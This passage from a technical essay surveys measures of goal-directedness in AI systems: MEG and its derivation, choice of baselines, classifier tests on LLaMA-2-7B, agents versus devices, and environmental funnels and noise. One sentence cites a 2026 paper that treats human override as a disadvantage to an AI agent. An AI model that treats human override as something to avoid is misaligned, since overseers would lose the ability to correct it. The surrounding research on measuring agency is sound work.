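where E_π[u] is the system's expected utility and E_β[u] is the expected utility of the soft value iteration policy for β. If the system does better than this policy, β is too low. Their Algorithm 1 uses the difference to adjust β:

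1. Choose a starting value of β and a learning rate.
2. Run soft value iteration to get the policy for this β.
3. Compute E_π[u] − E_β[u].
4. Multiply the difference by the learning rate and add it to β.
5. Repeat from step 2 until β settles, then return the policy's advantage over the uniform policy in predictive accuracy.

For the one-move mouse with utilities of +1 and −1, the algorithm starts at β = 0 with a learning rate of 1. The uniform policy has an expected utility of 0 and the mouse has 0.6, so β rises to 0.6. The next two steps raise β to 0.663 and 0.683, and it approaches log 2. Predictive accuracy as a function of β has no local maximum below the global one, so the algorithm can't get stuck. For a perfect mouse, β grows without bound, but the score converges to 0.69.

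The observer doesn't need an explicit causal model but must be able to run different policies in the environment, so recorded behavior alone isn't enough. MacDermott and colleagues also expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments.

If the system's policy is unknown, the observer can average over recorded runs. This estimate is too high on average, though the paper calls it unbiased, because the observer chooses β to fit the same runs used to compute the score. After one run of the one-move maze, the best β is plus or minus infinity and the estimate is 0.69 nats, even for a mouse that chooses by flipping a coin. After ten runs, the coin-flipping mouse still scores 0.05 nats on average. The error approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

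### Only expected utility matters

The result below follows from MacDermott and colleagues' formula for the rate of change, though they don't state it. Let A(β) be how much better the soft value iteration policy for β predicts the system's actions than the uniform policy does.

1. At β = 0 this policy is uniform, so A(0) = 0 for every system.
2. Adding up the rate of change from 0 to β gives A(β) = β × E_π[u] − ∫ E_b[u] db, with the integral running from 0 to β. The integral doesn't involve the system at all. Two systems with the same expected utility therefore have the same A(β) for every β, and so the same MEG.
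3. At the best β the rate of change is zero, so the predicting policy has the same expected utility as the system. By step 2, it also has the same MEG. Its advantage in predicting its own actions is its KL divergence from the uniform policy, so this divergence is the system's MEG.
4. A policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy is the sum of log |A| over all decisions minus the policy's entropy. The predicting policy has the highest entropy for its expected utility, so it has the lowest divergence.

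Together these steps give

MEG(π) = the minimum of KL(ρ, uniform) over all policies ρ with E_ρ[u] = E_π[u]

For optimal policies, β is infinite and the result holds as a limit. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar expression differently, by adding up the log-probabilities along a run. The values of successive states cancel, leaving the expected reward minus the value of the starting state.

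MEG is therefore close to Garrabrant's measure with the two distributions swapped. Both give the lowest price of a result this good, but in MEG the system can pay only by changing its actions. (Large-deviations theory has a name for this kind of lowest price, the rate function.)

We can check the result with the two-move mouse. The policy from soft value iteration gets the cheese with probability 4/7 and has a KL divergence of 0.23 nats from the uniform policy. Another mouse always makes the first move correctly and makes the second correctly with probability 4/7. It gets the cheese just as often, but its divergence from the uniform policy is 0.70 nats. Its MEG is still 0.23 nats, because a policy can get the cheese that often while diverging from uniform by only 0.23 nats.

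A system can therefore be perfectly predictable and competent but have a low score. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 3 and 4, and a system always takes the one worth 3. Its expected utility is 3, and the most random policy with that average takes the action worth 4 nearly half the time. The system's MEG is 0.09 nats out of a possible 1.10, because the goal of maximizing this utility explains its behavior poorly. A utility function that ranked the system's chosen action highest would give the same behavior the full 1.10.

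The penalty includes only actions because MEG uses *causal entropy*, which counts the randomness of each action given what the system knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer give an example of what goes wrong if we use the entropy of whole runs instead. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. A model based on whole runs treats the shortcut's good outcome as something the agent can choose for a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. No policy can control which outcome the shortcut leads to, and under causal entropy the environment's probabilities cancel out of the comparison.

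### Adding random moves in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts at the top left and aims for the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. Wind blows toward the cliff and pushes the agent off course with probability 0.3. The agent gets a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

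They tested policies that take a random action with probability ε and otherwise act optimally. These are the scores for the environment's own reward function:

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (nats) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The scores fall toward zero as expected, but the first drop is surprisingly large. A fully optimal policy with the same one-square goal scores 37.8 nats in the paper's other experiment, and making one action in ten random removes about 94% of that.

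The policy is still easy to predict, so unpredictability doesn't explain why MEG is only 2.4. If the agent has four moves and ε is 0.1, it makes the optimal move with probability 0.925, which puts it 1.04 nats from the uniform policy at each move. A score of 37.8 requires at least 28 moves, so over a whole run the policy is at least 29 nats from uniform.

The derivation above suggests that this happens because the policy moves randomly as often near the cliff, where random moves lose a lot of reward, as it does elsewhere. A maximum entropy policy can get the same average reward by moving randomly less often near the cliff and much more often where mistakes matter little. The reward function therefore predicts a pattern of random moves quite unlike the agent's. When MEG is used to compare trained systems, small error rates that are equally common in every state are likely to have a large effect.

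The slight rise from 0.001 to 0.008 at the end is also odd, since known-utility MEG involves no sampling noise here. One possibility is that a policy that heads for the goal along the cliff but moves at random 90% of the time has lower expected utility than the uniform policy, which always moves at random. MEG also rises as expected utility falls below the uniform policy's.

### Maximizers, minimizers and ties

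A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also has a MEG of 0.19. The best prediction of its actions uses β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that they are measuring how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that reliably missing the cheese is no more accidental than reliably finding it. The early reader agreed, wanting a measure that gives a superintelligent AI a high score relative to human values whether it promotes them or does the exact opposite.

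The authors recognize that others may prefer a negative score for the second mouse. They suggest multiplying MEG by −1 whenever a policy does worse than the uniform policy, but omit this for simplicity. Reporting the sign of β alongside the score would also work.

The two mice score the same because the cheese problem is symmetrical. In general, the best and worst policies for a utility function can score very differently. In the earlier trip with ten intersections, 20 of 59,049 sequences of turns lead to the airport. A driver who always arrives has a MEG of log(59,049/20) = 8.0 nats. A driver who always avoids the airport has a MEG of about 0.0003 nats, since nearly every random trip misses it too.

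Ties between optimal policies also lower the score. The early reader objected that the maximum depends on the optimal policy being unique, which it may not always be. MacDermott agreed that it isn't always unique, but thought that MEG handles ties correctly. He argued that following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal than following the only one, because it could more easily happen by accident. If every policy is optimal, none should get the maximum score. A driver with three exits scores log 3 = 1.10 nats for always taking the only one that leads to the airport. If two of them lead there, the driver scores log(3/2) = 0.41 nats, whether they always take the same one or alternate between the two.

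The reader also asked whether the score changes smoothly for policies that are only nearly optimal. MacDermott thought, from memory, that MEG increases with a policy's expected utility above the uniform policy's level and decreases with it below that level, but had not worked through a proof. The derivation above confirms this. Because A(β) is β × E_π[u] minus a term that doesn't involve the system, the slope of MEG with respect to expected utility is β, which is positive above the uniform policy's level and negative below it. The score approaches its maximum continuously, but the slope becomes infinite there, which fits the steep drop in CliffWorld.

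A further objection was that MEG can't rule out accidents of another kind. A stone may happen to be exactly the right size to seal a bottle, and to tell whether this is luck, we would have to change the size of the opening and see whether the stone adapts. Kenton and colleagues had already proposed such a test in *Discovering Agents* (2023), which identifies agents as systems that adapt when the workings of their environment change. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the earlier test needs someone to label some variables as "mechanisms", and that it finds an agent in the mouse example only with these labels. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that MEG may not carry over to new conditions, and suggest computing it on behavior recorded after the environment has changed.

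### Relation to inverse reinforcement learning, and later work

Inverse reinforcement learning with maximum causal entropy starts from features of behavior, such as how much time a driver spends on highways, and finds the most random policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. The solution assigns a weight to each feature, and the weighted sum serves as the inferred reward function. Ziebart and colleagues designed the method to work with imperfect demonstrations and tested it on five noisy recordings of attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. An earlier method, which looked for a reward function that would make the recorded flights optimal, produced a poor controller because no such function existed. The maximum causal entropy method produced a controller that did at least as well as the demonstrations.

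MEG uses the same mathematics for a different purpose, which is to score a goal that the observer supplies. The goal need not be a weighted sum of features, and the only average MEG has to match is the goal's expected utility. When MEG also searches for a goal, it is closer to the original method.

Work since 2024 has cited MEG more than it has used it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an AI agent. It assumes that the agent behaves much as it would if it were maximizing some objective. Its calculations need four further assumptions, the first of which is that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. The paper acknowledges that a measure of goal-directedness is relative to a goal, but argues that this affects only which goal we attribute to the agent, not whether the disadvantage applies.

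Arghal and colleagues discuss MEG but compare their maze-walking language model with an optimal policy instead of a random one. They report the share of its moves that are optimal and the distance between its action probabilities and those of the optimal policy, which they define as splitting probability evenly among tied moves. A model that always breaks ties the same way looks less than optimal on the second measure but would get full credit under MEG. Their experiments also show a practical difficulty that would affect MEG. After reasoning at length, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to its chosen move, which hides its uncertainty, so they had to estimate its policy by running it repeatedly and counting its moves.

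Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that MEG can work when several agents interact. In their example, two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time, and each one's best move depends on what the other does. The computation needed to find a stable pair of strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is an obstacle to predicting what the mice will do, but scoring one of them doesn't require finding such a pair. If the observer knows how the second mouse behaves, they can treat it as part of the first one's environment, as Ziebart and colleagues do for games in which agents take turns. The score then applies only to a mouse facing that rival.

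## Choosing the baseline

An agent starts at the left end of a corridor and walks 20 steps right, to the far end. A baseline that flips a fair coin for every step would take the same path about once in a million tries, so the agent scores 20 bits. A baseline that flips the coin once and then keeps to that direction would take the same path half the time, so the agent scores 1 bit. If the baseline instead repeats its previous step 90% of the time, the agent scores 1 bit for the first step and about 0.15 bits for each of the other 19, or 3.9 bits in total. The agent's behavior, its goal and the formula are the same in all three cases, so the differences in score come entirely from the baseline.

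Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices like this: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. They call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them. "Arbitrary" seems too strong when the measurer has a question to answer. To find out whether the agent is wandering, the measurer should use the repeated coin flips. The single flip is the right baseline if the measurer already knows that the agent keeps to one direction and wants to know whether it prefers the right.

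### Uniform actions and uniform policies

With a uniform policy as the baseline, only aimless movement counts as unremarkable. This baseline needs no data, and two people who agree on the list of actions will compute the same score. But the score depends on how the list divides the actions. If the corridor's designer splits "right" into "right slowly" and "right quickly", the uniform policy goes right two-thirds of the time, and the same walk scores 11.7 bits instead of 20.

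A measurer can also draw at random from all deterministic policies. Such a draw picks one action for each state and repeats it whenever the state recurs. In the corridor this changes nothing, since the agent leaves each square only once. But suppose an agent faces the same fork 20 times and goes right every time. It scores 20 bits against uniform actions but only 1 bit against a random policy, which would also have repeated its first choice. Random policies therefore make consistency within a state unremarkable, but not consistency across states, so a simple habit like going right everywhere still looks astonishing. (The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy avoids this by giving simpler policies more weight.)

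Neither baseline is useful for a language model, whose actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words it writes one at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the uniform policy has an entropy of log 50,000 = 10.8 nats per token, but fluent text is far more predictable. If the model's entropy is 2 nats per token, its KL divergence from uniform is 8.8 nats per token, or about 4,400 nats for a 500-token reply on any subject.

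Scoring the model for a particular goal doesn't solve this. Suppose it recommends one of two products with equal probability, each in a fixed ten-token sentence. A baseline that picks tokens at random produces a given ten-token sentence with a log-probability of −108 nats. For the goal of recommending the first product, this model has a MEG of about 53 nats, and a model that always recommends the first product has a MEG of 108. If the baseline instead writes one of the two sentences at random, the models score 0 and 0.69 nats, so nearly all of the 108 nats came from being able to write the sentence.

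### What would have happened without the system

The default distribution in Garrabrant's measure is a baseline of this kind. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048, so a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. If a housemate would have tidied it half the time anyway, the robot would score 1 bit.

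This baseline makes whatever the world would have produced anyway unremarkable. Another commenter showed why that matters with a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either hold or break in one of a zillion ways. If all the outcomes on the list count as equally likely, anything that ranks unbroken physics first looks like a superb optimizer. (Baselines over physical states have to deal with the same problem.)

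The score can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with the system. If the observer lowers the assumed chance of a tidy room without the robot from 1/2,048 to one in a million, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to about 20, even though it does the same work. The baseline also gives a system credit just for being present. In the airport example, the car stays where it is without a driver, so any driver who arrives gets an infinite score, even one who got there by turning at random.

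### Policies that are optimal for random rewards

Xu and Rivera don't name a goal at all. They ask whether a policy looks more like the result of maximizing some reward than like a random draw, and generate policies for comparison in three ways:

- *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) draws at random from all deterministic policies.
- *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) gives every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
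- *Uniform sparsity sampling* (USS) does the same, but only some transitions get a reward and the rest get zero or close to it.

USS is meant to favor simple goals, because a reward function with fewer entries is simpler. It should also favor farsighted policies, because the nearest reward may be many steps away.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a likelihood ratio:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

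Other versions compare USS with UPS or URS. When URS is the baseline, only a preference for sparse rewards raises the score, because policies drawn from URS already maximize some reward.

Calculating the ratio directly would require going through every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of both kinds of policy and train a classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier assigns probability c to a policy having come from URS, then G = c/(1 − c) by Bayes' rule. When the classifier can't tell which kind a policy is, c = 0.5 and G = 1, or 0 bits. At c = 0.9, G is 9, or 3.2 bits.

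They first tested this on 10,000 small, deterministic MDPs, each with ten states and four actions. In every state, at least one action is a *self-loop*, which leaves the system in the same state. They computed optimal policies for sparse random rewards in half of the MDPs and used random policies in the other half. Self-loops were the best single predictor of whether a policy was optimal or random. The second best was the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and the third was how long the policy takes to start repeating itself. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

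The reason for the self-loops is easiest to see when every transition has a reward. A random policy takes a self-loop in at least a quarter of the states on average. An optimal policy does so less often, because a system that takes a self-loop once will repeat it forever and keep getting the same reward. The average self-loop gives a reward of 0 per step, while the best of ten self-loops gives 0.82 on average, so leaving usually earns more. Xu and Rivera chose their features partly because Turner and colleagues had found that optimal policies tend to keep their options open.

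The method depends on the environment having this kind of structure. When Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for MDPs with random transition probabilities, the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly, and the most common one occurred only one to three times. If URS and UPS produce nearly the same distribution, no policy can score high. But counting repeated policies in 10,000 draws can detect only strong concentration. Ten states and four actions allow about a million policies. Even if only a tenth of them were ever optimal, all equally often, the most common one would usually occur just three times.

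Policies can also be so easy to tell apart that the classifier's probabilities crowd near 0 and 1, which makes the ratio unreliable. Xu and Rivera suggest working in stages, since the ratio of USS to UPS is the ratio of USS to URS times the ratio of URS to UPS. In bits, the stages' values are added. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right is 20 bits from coin flips, 19 for keeping to one direction and 1 for that direction being correct. In their small MDPs, however, the classifier couldn't separate USS from URS with the features they had.

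Xu and Rivera ran a larger experiment in Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. They trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, and their classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups. They then took policies trained on the game's own reward and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The scores should have fallen but stayed about the same. They also didn't change when Xu and Rivera swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west. Actions that had left the taxi in place mostly still did after the swap, and Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were measuring how often a policy stays put. Policies that maximize reward in these environments rarely stay put, but a classifier that learns to detect this will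 also give high scores to other policies that keep moving.

### The test on LLaMA-2-7B

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced dense and sparse rewards with dense and sparse training losses. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The dense version learned from every token in a text, while the sparse versions learned from only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell the dense version from a sparse one by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

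The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, Orca-Math. It rated the one-token models as the sparsest, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense models. Its accuracy for the dense loss was above 70%. Direct preference optimization trains a model to favor the answers people prefer and gives one training signal per text. The classifier labeled a model trained this way as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

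These results show that a classifier can recognize how a model was trained. They are weak evidence about goals, because nobody has shown that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera warn against assuming that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed policies, since that is the hypothesis they want to test. They also acknowledge that the classifier may have learned quirks of their fine-tuning process, and that they haven't shown it works on other types of models. Another possibility is that the classifier detected how much the fine-tuning changed the model, since a model that learns from one token per text has less to learn from.

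Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that different systems, or even parts of one system, can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used classifiers to try to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations instead of weights and compared variants of one pretrained model. Those variants probably still share much of their internal organization. The result gives more reason to doubt that such a classifier would work on unrelated models.

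### Devices instead of noise

The agent in the corridor might simply follow the rule "repeat your last step unless there is a wall ahead". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make rules like this the alternative to a goal. They describe a *device* by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by what it is trying to achieve. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

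P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many specific agents or devices.

Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, but someone who describes the stone as wanting to reach the ground would still have to explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

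Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. They describe the triangle either as an agent that tries to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate, or as a device whose next move depends only on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. This table gives the improbability of three paths under each explanation, in nats, so the lowest number in each row marks the best explanation. The column for uniform moves, which isn't in the paper, is the number of steps times log 4.

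| Path | Steps | Uniform moves | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 25 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a detour | 66 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves | 100 | 138.6 | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Running in circles is far from random. The device explanation, which treats the movement as a simple reactive rule, beats uniformly random moves by 16.7 nats. But the agent explanation, that the mover wants a balloon, does worse than random moves. For a detour that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, the agent explanation still wins. It beats random moves by 19.5 nats and the device explanation by 11.5, so a simple reactive rule accounts for 8 of the 19.5 nats.

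For the random path, Orseau and colleagues' method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because the only two options are device and agent. If uniformly random moves were a third option with the same prior probability, that option would get about 0.95. A baseline made up of devices should therefore include plain noise as well.

The result also depends on which goals the agent can have. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal explains this path much worse than a device does (92.1 nats against 64.5). When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal, the agent's figure fell to 30.3 nats.

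The set of devices must not be too broad either. A long enough program can imitate any agent by containing a planner and a goal. If the prior depends only on program length, the penalty for this imitation is at most the length of the planner, which limits how much evidence of agency any behavior can provide. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing slow programs. But agents are not penalized for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Xu and Rivera consider this treatment of devices more elegant than their own random policies, which roughly approximate it.

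Two other approaches avoid comparing explanations. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them in a given decision problem. Without limits on the goal, this consistency is easy to achieve because, as Abel and colleagues point out, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior. Arghal and colleagues measure how far behavior falls short of the optimal policy. In their larger mazes, however, the language model made more mistakes when it was further from the goal, so the measured shortfall depends partly on where the model starts.

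### Untrained networks

A neural network with random weights has had no training that could give it a goal, but its architecture still makes some behaviors more likely than others. If such networks are the baseline, behavior that is typical of the architecture before training doesn't count as a deviation.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, used untrained networks to measure how hard tasks are. They generated 10,000 networks for each of three small architectures and ran every network 20 times on five standard control tasks. More than 3% of the networks without hidden layers solved CartPole, a task that requires keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. A trained network that solves CartPole therefore scores at most 5.1 bits against a baseline of such networks, even though pushing the cart at random usually lets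 the pole fall within a few dozen steps.

If a fraction p of random networks do at least as well as the network being scored, someone guessing weights needs to try 1/p networks on average to match it. The score, −log₂ p, is the base-2 logarithm of that number. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, none of the 10,000 networks of any architecture met the standard for a solution. A solution therefore probably scores more than 13 bits, but the sample is too small to determine how many more.

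Small changes to the architecture can change the baseline a lot. In the continuous-control version of MountainCar, one in a thousand networks with two hidden layers scored 73.5 or more. After Oller and colleagues added bias terms, constants added to each unit's input, fewer than one in a thousand scored above zero. But switching between uniform and normally distributed weights made almost no difference. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021), which builds on this method, allows any distribution over networks, including one that mixes architectures.

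Random networks also tend to compute simple functions. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) shows that a random network's output often stays the same even when its input changes a lot. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) finds a similar tendency in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, but random networks strongly favor those that give the same answer nearly every time. So a random network in the corridor may well go the same way at every square, which would make this baseline closer to the single coin flip than to 20 separate ones.

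This tendency isn't universal. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) reproduces it for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. But with some other units and larger weights, the only bias left is that reversing all the inputs reverses the output. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) traces the bias to components such as ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization, and finds that other architectures can favor functions of any level of complexity. The baseline should therefore be untrained networks with the same architecture and the same way of setting initial weights as the network being measured.

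Untrained copies don't help with language models because they write gibberish, so fluency would again dominate the score. A *reference model*, such as the same model before a particular stage of training, also writes fluent text, so the score reflects only how the two models differ. This makes it the natural baseline for testing what a stage of training added, but a goal that both models pursue equally strongly doesn't show up at all.

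### Does the score depend on what the observer knows?

A probability usually reflects somebody's knowledge. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that learning how an agent works would then make its results count as less optimized. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to conclude that it isn't optimizing, and someone who knew everything would have to conclude that nothing is an optimizer.

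Altair replied that Yudkowsky's score uses the beliefs of someone who assumes there is no optimizer, not the observer's actual beliefs. Baker thought this was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that the score measures how much optimization takes place without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

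The tidying robot example supports Altair's reply. The robot's score of 11 bits depends on what the observer expects of the room without the robot. Reading the robot's source code doesn't change that expectation, so a fully understood robot still scores 11 bits. Baker's objection therefore fails as long as the baseline leaves the robot out.

But another commenter replied that figuring out the default distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good default distribution should reflect that difference. Yet to build one, the observer must already know how hard each result is to get in each setting, which is close to what the score was supposed to measure. Altair hoped for a more objective basis in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a state, but was still working through the math.

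The participant who introduced the robot suggested replacing beliefs with a controlled experiment. An experimenter would set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot in it, then do the same without the robot. This makes the probabilities matters of fact, but small ones take many runs to estimate. To be 95% confident that the room tidies itself less than once in 2,048 tries, the experimenter would need about 6,100 runs in which it never does.

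The experiment doesn't determine what the control should be. The experimenter could remove the robot, or leave it in the room and send random commands to its motors. The second control might well produce a tidy room more often. The commenter is right that this choice comes before any measurement.

### Matching the baseline to the question

The baseline works like a control group. It should match the system in everything the measurer wants to take for granted and differ only in what they want to test.

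| Question | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| Does the system do better at a small task than aimless movement would? | Uniform policy |
| Does a goal explain the behavior better than a habit does? | Simple reactive rules, plus noise |
| How much did the system change the outcome? | The same situation without it, or with its likely replacement |
| Does a policy look like the result of maximizing some unknown reward? | Random policies, compared with policies that are optimal for random rewards |
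| How much did training contribute to performance on a control task? | Untrained networks of the same architecture |
| What did a stage of training add to a language model? | The model before that stage |

Researchers should choose the baseline before they look at the behavior. Otherwise they can get almost any score they like by picking a baseline to produce it. For example, a baseline that already behaves the way the system does gives a score of zero.

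If two baselines seem equally reasonable, the scores against both are worth reporting, because the two baselines can rank systems differently. Suppose a second agent gets through a maze with 12 forks where the correct turn alternates between left and right. Against coin flips, it scores 12 bits, less than the corridor agent's 20. Against the baseline that repeats its last move 90% of the time, it scores 37.5 bits and the corridor agent scores 3.9.

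## Separating the agent's contribution from the environment's

A ball released anywhere in a bowl nearly always ends up at the bottom. Suppose we divide the inside of the bowl into 1,024 patches of equal area. A baseline that picks a patch at random picks the bottom one once in 1,024 tries on average, so the ball scores 10 bits even though it didn't choose anything. A toy car too weak to climb the sides would also end up at the bottom, however it steered. If the baseline instead steers the car at random and then lets gravity act, the car still ends up at the bottom every time, so it scores 0 bits.

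In funnels like this bowl, a system gets credit for results that the environment produced. The environment can also add noise, which hides good choices, and its layout affects which of the system's choices an observer sees.

### Funnels

A score against random states splits exactly into a part for the environment and a part for the agent:

−log₂ P(target, random state) = log₂ [P(target, random policy) / P(target, random state)] − log₂ P(target, random policy)

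The first term on the right is the environment's share. It measures how much more often the target comes about when a random policy acts in the environment than when someone picks a state at random. The last term is the agent's share. Here are three cases, each with a target of one patch in 1,024:

| Case | Score against random states (bits) | Agent's share (bits) | Environment's share (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
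| A car in one bowl ends at the bottom | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A car between two equal bowls steers into the left one and ends at its bottom | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| A car climbs to a peak that random driving reaches once in 2²⁰ tries | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The environment's share is negative for the peak because gravity works against the car. A baseline over states gives all three cars the same score.

Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) doesn't try to separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. Flint defines optimizing systems as parts of the universe that move predictably toward a small set of target configurations, so a ball and the bowl it rolls in qualify together. This describes the whole system reasonably well but, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Discovering Agents* (2022), it doesn't identify an agent. Flint also proposes asking whether a system is redirectable,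 but they reply that changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. Tilting the bowl, for example, moves the ball's resting place.

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, by Daniel Filan, contains the best-known objection to comparing a system with its absence. Some definitions, including Yudkowsky's, count a system as optimizing an objective when the objective does much better than it would if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. Filan's counterexample, which he credits largely to Abram Demski, is the lid of a water bottle. If an open bottle keeps its water for a month once in 1,000 times, the lid scores about 10 bits. Yet Filan thinks the lid is only a rigid object that some optimizer designed to keep water in.

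Measured against random policies, a bottle lid scores 0 bits of goal-directedness because it can do only one thing. Random arrangements of the lid's plastic would almost never seal a bottle, so using them as the baseline would give the lid a very high score. The baseline should therefore randomize what the system does and keep its construction fixed.

Filan concedes that the lid isn't a very compelling case against Yudkowsky, who already excludes things that are easier to describe as rigid objects. Filan's second example is his own liver. It is complicated, and without it he would be dead and earning nothing, but it seems wrong to say that it optimizes his bank balance. A baseline over policies doesn't help here, because a liver has something like a policy in how it responds to what is in the blood, and one that responded at random would also kill its owner. One commenter suggested calling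 the liver a health optimizer, since it affects the bank balance only through health. The commenter added that this approach needs a penalty for complicated goals, because otherwise the best description of anything would be that it maximizes its own exact physical effects.

### Noise

Suppose a game offers two options. Option A wins with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4, so a player who flips a coin between them wins half the time. Another player always chooses A. If an observer records the choices, each one contributes log(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats. If the observer records only wins and losses, the comparison is between winning 60% of the time and winning 50% of the time:

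0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.02 nats

After 100 rounds, the choices have given 69 nats of evidence and the results only 2.

This is an example of the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If two distributions go through the same process, the KL divergence between them can't increase. Here the process is the game, which turns both players' choices into wins and losses by the same rules. We can find the missing 0.67 nats by calculating the divergence for choices and results together, in two different orders:

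1. The choice contributes 0.69 nats. The result then adds nothing, because anyone who chooses A has the same chance of winning.
2. The result contributes 0.02 nats, and the choice then adds the rest. After a win, the first player certainly chose A, while the coin-flipper chose it with probability 0.6. This difference is worth −log 0.6 = 0.51 nats. After a loss, the corresponding figure is −log 0.4 = 0.92 nats. The average is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67.

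Both orders give 0.69 in total. An observer who sees only the results misses the 0.67.

The inequality also explains the bowl example. If every policy leads to the same place, the divergence between outcomes is zero, however unusual the steering is. The ball appeared to produce 10 bits of outcome with 0 bits of choice because the baseline picked patches directly instead of sending random actions through the bowl.

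Both figures for the game are correct. The 0.69 nats measure how consistently the player chooses the better option, and the 0.02 nats measure how far those choices shift the results from the random baseline. If A won with probability 0.501 and B with 0.499, the choices would still score 0.69 nats, but the results would score only two millionths of a nat.

MEG for the goal of winning behaves like the score for choices. It is 0.69 nats whenever A is better, by any margin, because always choosing A is then the only optimal policy. It drops to zero if the options are equal, and returns to 0.69 if A is even slightly worse, because the player is then a perfect minimizer. When the options are nearly equal, a tiny error in the measurer's model of the game can make a maximizer look like a minimizer. Anyone who uses MEG should therefore also report how much expected utility the system gains over the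 baseline.

### Luck and control

Random play filtered to keep only the winning rounds is a poor model of a successful player, because the filter changes how often each option wins as well as how often it is chosen. In the game above, A would be the choice in 60% of the remaining rounds. The filtered process diverges from ordinary random play by −log 0.5 = 0.69 nats per round. Choosing A 60% of the time accounts for only 0.02 of this. The other 0.67 comes from making options that win 60% or 40% of the time win always, which no policy can do. The tail-probability score has the same weakness, since a single win scores 0.69 nats whether the player chose A or was lucky with B.

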